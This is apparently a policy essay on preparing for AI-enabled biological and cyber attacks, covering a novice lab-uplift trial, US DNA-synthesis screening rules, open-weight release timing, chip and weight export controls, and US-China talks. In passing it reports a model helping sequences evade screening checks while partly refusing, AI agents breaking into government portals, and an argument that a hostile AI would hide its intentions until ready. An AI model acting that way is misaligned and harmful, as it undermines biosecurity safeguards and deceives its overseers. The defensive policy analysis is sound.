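Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages across the four main tasks, and at 21 of them, more people in the AI group reached the stage. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

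The participants' reports suggest why the help was modest. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, presumably because video shows careful hand movements. The AI users became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not tell that the recommendations were wrong.

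The result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting that rise would require a little over 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

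The study is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. GPT-5.5 is a stronger model, and Hong and colleagues warn that specialised biology models already make fewer of the errors that held their participants back. Novices will also get better at using AI, and people may connect models to automated laboratories. Teran describes a project in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through the company Ginkgo Bioworks, though automated laboratories still cannot switch between tasks as a person can.

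The work may also be harder for an attacker than the trial suggests, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials and did not have to combine the steps into one project. The trial also did not test people who already had laboratory skills, the group that OpenAI's specialists expected to gain most.

AI seems to help more with planning than with laboratory work. AISI had found a large advantage from AI when non-experts only had to write a protocol, but Hong and colleagues found nothing close to that when people had to do the laboratory work.

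### Rules on DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checking who the customer is, and refusing suspicious orders. Screening works whichever AI model an attacker used, so it is one of the few defences that open weights do not directly weaken. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American approach since 2002 as a series of reactive steps, starting with voluntary screening by companies.

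The United States nearly had a binding rule in place before either warning. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued that April by the White House science office (OSTP), directed agencies to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, the suppliers' duties were to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, an executive order gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

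It took 18 months. In June 2026 Ossoff (2026), a US senator, wrote to the science office that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. In July the White House issued a policy on dangerous biological research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that it makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing risky work. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that in October suppliers were still waiting for the promised guidance, though from 13 October they would have to judge sequences by what they do as well as by their resemblance to listed ones.

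The replacement came on 5 November 2026. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, it is considerably stricter than the old framework:

- Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised.
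- Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy still covers only people and organisations with federal research money, which someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek. Suppliers may decide to screen all their customers, since many sell to both funded and unfunded buyers, but nothing requires them to. NIST's work also depends on funding that it may not get.

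*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays specialists' reactions from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary screening to screening that somebody checks. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the new rules to make misuse harder but criticised an exemption for short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules don't cover the DNA-printing machines laboratories already own, and that people can make dangerous pathogens without ordering DNA.

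Congress could extend screening to every customer. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill, S. 3741, on 4 February 2026, and the House has its own version. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter supporting compulsory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. By mid-November neither bill had become law.

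*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American initiative with parallel ones in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects screening to spread mainly because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers, and less because of diplomacy. That incentive is weaker for suppliers with few American customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and argues that one supplier with lax rules can undo the work of the rest.

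Better AI models also make screening harder. Analysts told Teran that S. 3741 relies on checking whether an order resembles a known threat, while AI design tools may produce harmful sequences that don't. On a SecureBio test of whether a model can get sequences past such checks, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as its predecessor. It refused fully or partly in 23% of attempts, but in those attempts it still usually submitted a partly correct answer. A rule written for the models of 2025 may therefore protect less by the time it takes effect.

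### Vaccines, monitoring and the companies' own measures

Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help against both natural and deliberate epidemics. Research funding, however, has been falling. Teran found in spring 2026 that cuts to American academic funding had left some laboratories able to continue existing work but not start anything new.

Detection at the border is also weak. Federal agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire. The commentary attributes past successes more to luck than design.

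AI companies moved faster, but mainly to protect their own products. Anthropic and OpenAI had new safeguards running on the day they released the models in question. In April 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, only to approved customers. Its early partners include the vaccine maker Moderna. Like Project Glasswing, this gave selected users a stronger tool first, but OpenAI designed the model for general research and has not asked its partners to prepare for a particular threat.

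### Time needed and time available

| Event | Date | Months after May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on Anthropic's closed model | May 2025 | 0 |
| Open-weight models match Opus 4, using CAISI's general lag of eight months | January 2026 (projected) | 8 |
| Screening for buyers with US federal money | October 2027 | 29 |
| Screening for all US suppliers, if Congress acts in January 2027 and officials write the rules within a year | January 2028 at the earliest | 32 |

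The US government spent about 18 months deciding on its screening policy and has allowed 11 more to put it into effect. No published estimate of the lag comes near 29 months. If the government had kept the 2024 framework in force while it wrote a better one, researchers with federal money would have been under a weaker rule from the start. On this evidence, one could fairly call the window unused.

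RAND's findings support a different view, that the window was only ever partial. If open-weight models could already guide a skilled and motivated person in 2024, that person never had to wait for an open-weight equivalent of Opus 4, and the warnings of 2025 gave useful time only against people with less skill.

For beginners, the window may still be ahead. Hong and colleagues found that beginners using the best models of mid-2025 mostly failed, and an ability arrives only when people can use it in practice. Beginners may do better with 2026 models, however. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026 with the firmer warning about people who have some technical background. If open-weight models trail it by CAISI's general lag, one will match it in late December 2026, more than nine months before the American screening rule takes full effect.

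## What to do if open-weight releases come without warning

The projection for late December assumes that open-weight models will keep trailing closed ones by several months. A company near the frontier could close that gap by publishing its weights, and specialised biology models such as Evo 2 already appear with no known closed predecessor. Defenders would then have to rely on measures that don't depend on a warning.

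### Which defences depend on notice

In the earlier example, water companies needed two months to decide on new control software and four to install it. They had five months between the published finding and criminal use. Suppose instead that an open-weight model comes out two weeks after the finding of 1 May, and criminals again need a month to get it working. The criminals are then ready on 15 June, while the companies are still deciding.

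If the open-weight model comes first, testers can publish a finding only after its release. Let n be the time they take to do so and a the time attackers take to put the model to use. The preparation window is then:

W = a − n

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro a week after the model came out, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after. If attackers need a month to put a new model to use, defenders have between about ten days and three weeks to prepare after the evaluation. If nobody tests the model, defenders first learn what it can do when someone uses it in an attack.

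| Defence | What it depends on | If an open-weight model comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, as in Project Glasswing | A closed model that is ahead | Defenders get no head start |
| Rules and equipment ordered after a warning | A published finding | They arrive months late |
| Safeguards on closed models | Attackers having nothing as good to download | They protect very little |
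| DNA-order screening already in force | No warning | It works as before, for the buyers it covers |
| Design changes that block a whole type of attack, as in Firefox | No warning | They work until a model finds a way round them |
| Backups and disconnected old equipment | No warning | They still limit the damage |

A defence that takes six months can still be ready in time if work on it starts before the open-weight release. If the model comes out on 1 May and criminals have it working on 1 June, water companies have to start by 1 December, five months before the release.

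### Preparing on forecasts

To start that early, defenders have to act on a forecast, before any test shows the ability. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend this for biology. They think software companies may have needed only a few weeks to patch the flaws Mythos found. But vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and monitoring for new pathogens take much longer, so governments cannot wait until a model can help with biological weapons.

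Leicht and Phillips-Robins base their forecast on what developers are trying to build. Models trained to write software turned out to be good at hacking. The leading companies now want models that do biological research, so they expect those models to become useful for weapons too. Some developers expect the same. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson quote Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist of the Chinese company Tencent, who said in November that models' cyber ability "and soon the bio ability" would make real harm possible.

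The danger of acting on a forecast is that the money may be wasted. Let p be the probability of an attack, H the harm it would do, s the share of that harm a defence would prevent, and K the cost of the defence. Preparing is worth the money if:

p × s × H > K

Suppose the new control software costs $40 million, an attack would cost $400 million, and the software would prevent half the harm. The companies should buy it if they think an attack is more than 20% likely. A much weaker forecast can justify defences that are useful even without an attack. For example, a vaccine factory that can switch quickly between diseases also helps in a natural epidemic.

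Even specialists find it hard to estimate p. AISI, for example, wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy network. Forecasters can also focus on the wrong threat. A country might finish setting up screening for DNA orders just as attackers learn to work without placing them.

Governments can respond faster if they decide in advance what they would do. This costs little, but it would not have been enough for the water companies, which had one month and would still have needed four to install the defence. Where installation is slow, the forecast has to be strong enough to justify paying for the defence itself before the release.

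### General resilience

Bernardi and colleagues describe measures that depend less on knowing which ability comes next. They divide an attack into the harmful use of AI, the first harm and the wider impact, and look for ways to intervene before each. For an attack on a power or water system, their examples are:

- To avoid the use, countries can agree to prosecute attackers across borders and get better at detecting intrusions.
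- To defend against the first harm, operators can use AI in their security software and share information about attacks.
- To remedy the impact, they can keep spare capacity, plan rapid repairs and compensate the people affected.

Remedies depend least on the forecast. A waterworks that can run its pumps by hand can restore the supply whether an AI model, an ordinary criminal or a flood cut it off. Defences against the initial harm are more specific, because security software has to recognise the attack.

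Bernardi and colleagues argue that this kind of work is neglected for the most advanced AI, where most effort goes into limiting what models can do or who can use them. They compare it to adapting to climate change, which receives about 27% of climate finance by one OECD estimate. They also see it as a way to keep the benefits of open models, since a society that can cope with misuse has less reason to restrict releases.

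Resilience is hard to measure before a disaster. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes first defining the outcome, such as resilience to a particular forecast shock, and then identifying the capacities and resources that should produce it. So even work on general resilience requires some idea of what might happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested".

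Some of these measures, such as making backups, take days, but getting spare pumps and training repair crews can take years. They also cost money in years without an attack, when budgets are easiest to cut. Spare capacity works best against isolated attacks. If a region has crews to repair five waterworks at once and a new model lets criminals disable thirty in a week, most of the waterworks will have to wait for repairs. Attacks on many sites at once are more likely with an open-weight model, because many groups can get it on the same day. Repairs also cannot undo deaths in an epidemic.

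### Restricting materials and computing power

An attacker who has the model still needs other things, which for a biological attack include DNA, cells and laboratory equipment. Screening DNA orders does not depend on warning of a release, but it fails if the attacker finds a supplier that does not screen, and the American rule on screening is not yet fully in force.

A hacker needs little besides a computer and a way into the target, so computing power is the main thing governments could try to withhold. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a rule the US Commerce Department published on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to the combined computing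 power of linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, but GLM-5.3 would fit in the memory of 24 gaming cards. The rule can therefore slow a company that trains models, but it will not stop a criminal who runs a finished one. It also does not cover attackers based in countries that are not on its list.

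The rule could still help defenders indirectly by lengthening the lag, because a shortage of chips holds back Chinese developers. It took effect on publication, and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. But it requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, even for customers with no connection to China. It will lose its effect if China learns to make enough good chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks China is probably many years behind, but he says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy while they develop their own.

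### Restricting models and chips for good

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued for much stronger controls in a 2025 paper with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want chips tracked and model weights tightly secured, a strict regime that Toner rejects. By her account, they aim to keep misusable models away from terrorists and other criminals indefinitely, which they treat as a separate problem from the rivalry between great powers.

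Toner objects that these controls grow more invasive as training costs fall. If a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls by a factor of 3.6 a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues' figures imply, it will cost about $7.7 million in two years and $600,000 in four. Regulators would begin by supervising a few large companies and end up supervising universities and small firms. Something like this has already happened with less capable models. By 2024, as Bernardi and colleagues note, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3, which only a handful of companies could have matched in 2020.

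Supporters of restriction can reply that society cannot adapt to some harms. Leicht and Phillips-Robins do not support a permanent regime, but they consider perfect resilience to pathogens "nearly impossible". Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten that a hostile AI system would hide its intentions until it was ready, so society would get no small disaster to learn from.

This reply justifies buying time, but permanent restriction would still be unworkable because a single release would defeat the controls. Toner finds that many supporters of restriction, when pressed, want something closer to her own position, such as delaying open releases by a year or two while defenders prepare. She believes they damage their case by seeming to ask for permanent surveillance.

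Restrictions also take time to build. Companies could put features in chips that let governments check how people use the chips. Toner doubts that this would stop terrorists but thinks that, after much more technical work, it might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. If an open-weight model with a dangerous ability is already out, it is too late to contain that ability by locking down the weights of closed models.

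### Agreements between governments

No single country can restrict open-weight releases for everyone. The strongest open-weight developers are Chinese and the strongest closed developers are American, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the models that matter at present.

The United States and China have begun to talk, though not about open weights. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls super intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before the next summit, so that models could be tested before release. He also said they had agreed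 on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one result on AI, an understanding that people should always take part in military decisions that use it. Bessent announced no limit on open-weight releases, and he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

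The incident channel would help little against a release without warning, because a government would use it after something had gone wrong. Advance notice of strong open-weight releases would be more useful. It would also be easier to agree on than a ban, because neither country would have to give up a model. Moonshot and Z.ai already give the public about two weeks' notice.

China's own rules may matter sooner. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

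- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition by late October. Kimi K3 meets the second. The third is vague enough to cover many models, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree.

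Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes further draft controls on hacking tools. They would prohibit the export of certain AI systems that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and require a licence for some AI that finds software flaws. The law firm considers the scope unsettled. For example, it is unclear how the controls would apply to a general model like GLM-5.3, which can do both kinds of work.

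The ministry gave misuse by non-state actors as a reason for the controls. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. If officials grant every such licence automatically, the rules will hardly delay open releases. The exemption might speed some up because, as ChinaTalk points out, companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

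Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses that the controls were still a draft in mid-November. The only rule in force is a temporary duty to register exports, which began on 16 October. It did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open release, on 4 November.

Some Chinese developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. These measures could lengthen the lag in hacking ability even as the lag on general tests shrinks. Their effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro is unknown without a cyber evaluation, and users can restore some of the missing ability through further training.

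China could still either restrict open-weight models or keep allowing them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech Xi called for openness first and for security and control second, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. Beijing would have to decide before it could reach an agreement with the United States, and they would then need a way to check compliance. The agreement would fail if a capable developer in a third country published its weights. It would also give governments more power over which models people may use, a serious drawback for countries with no say in the talks.

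### Using open models for defence

If attackers and defenders get a model on the same day, defenders can at least use it too. When Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 breach, it didn't need anyone's approval to run the model and could keep data about the attack on its own computers.

The Next Web also quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His objection that attackers adapt faster than defenders is strongest where defenders have to change equipment they already use. Software developers have an advantage that doesn't depend on speed, because they see new code before anyone else. They can run the latest open-weight model on it and fix what the model finds before publishing, as Mozilla planned to do with its own system. But attackers can search old code as soon as the model comes out.

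An organisation with engineers can respond at low cost, because open-weight models are cheap to run. Toner recommends designing defensive tools, like Mozilla's system, to improve as models do. A hospital without engineers has to wait for a supplier to build and install a product.

Some companies publish models meant only for protection. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Shieldstral can help a business that offers an open-weight model to customers, but a criminal running the same open-weight model at home will leave Shieldstral out.

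### Early shocks

Some people see frequent open releases as a source of warning. Criminals try the worst uses of each new model soon after its release, so the public learns what the model can do while the damage is still small. A company can keep a closed model internal, with abilities that outsiders have never seen, and the first misuse may be much more serious.

Alexander reaches a similar policy for different reasons. He is neutral about open-weight models and does not expect them to last, but he would rather publish an honest prediction and wait for a first small disaster than use up political support on a ban that would fail. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. Most recorded attacks by non-state groups killed nobody, so the first sign might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He expects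 governments to restrict open models soon afterwards.

This approach accepts harm to the victims of those first attacks, which Alexander admits sounds callous. It also depends on each model being only slightly more dangerous than the last, but GLM-5.3 could build exploits that Kimi K3 had failed to build about a month earlier. If an ability goes from absent to useful in one release, the first attack may not be small.

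It is also unclear whether governments react as he expects. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and several US government pages before Trump spoke in Shenzhen against regulation. Those incidents involved closed models, and a deadly attack would be harder to ignore. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. China proposed its export controls the same month, but the timing does not show that one caused the other.

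Even a government that reacted at once would need time to build its defences. Software companies could release some fixes within days of a hacking attack, but vaccines and protective equipment would take much longer after a small biological attack.
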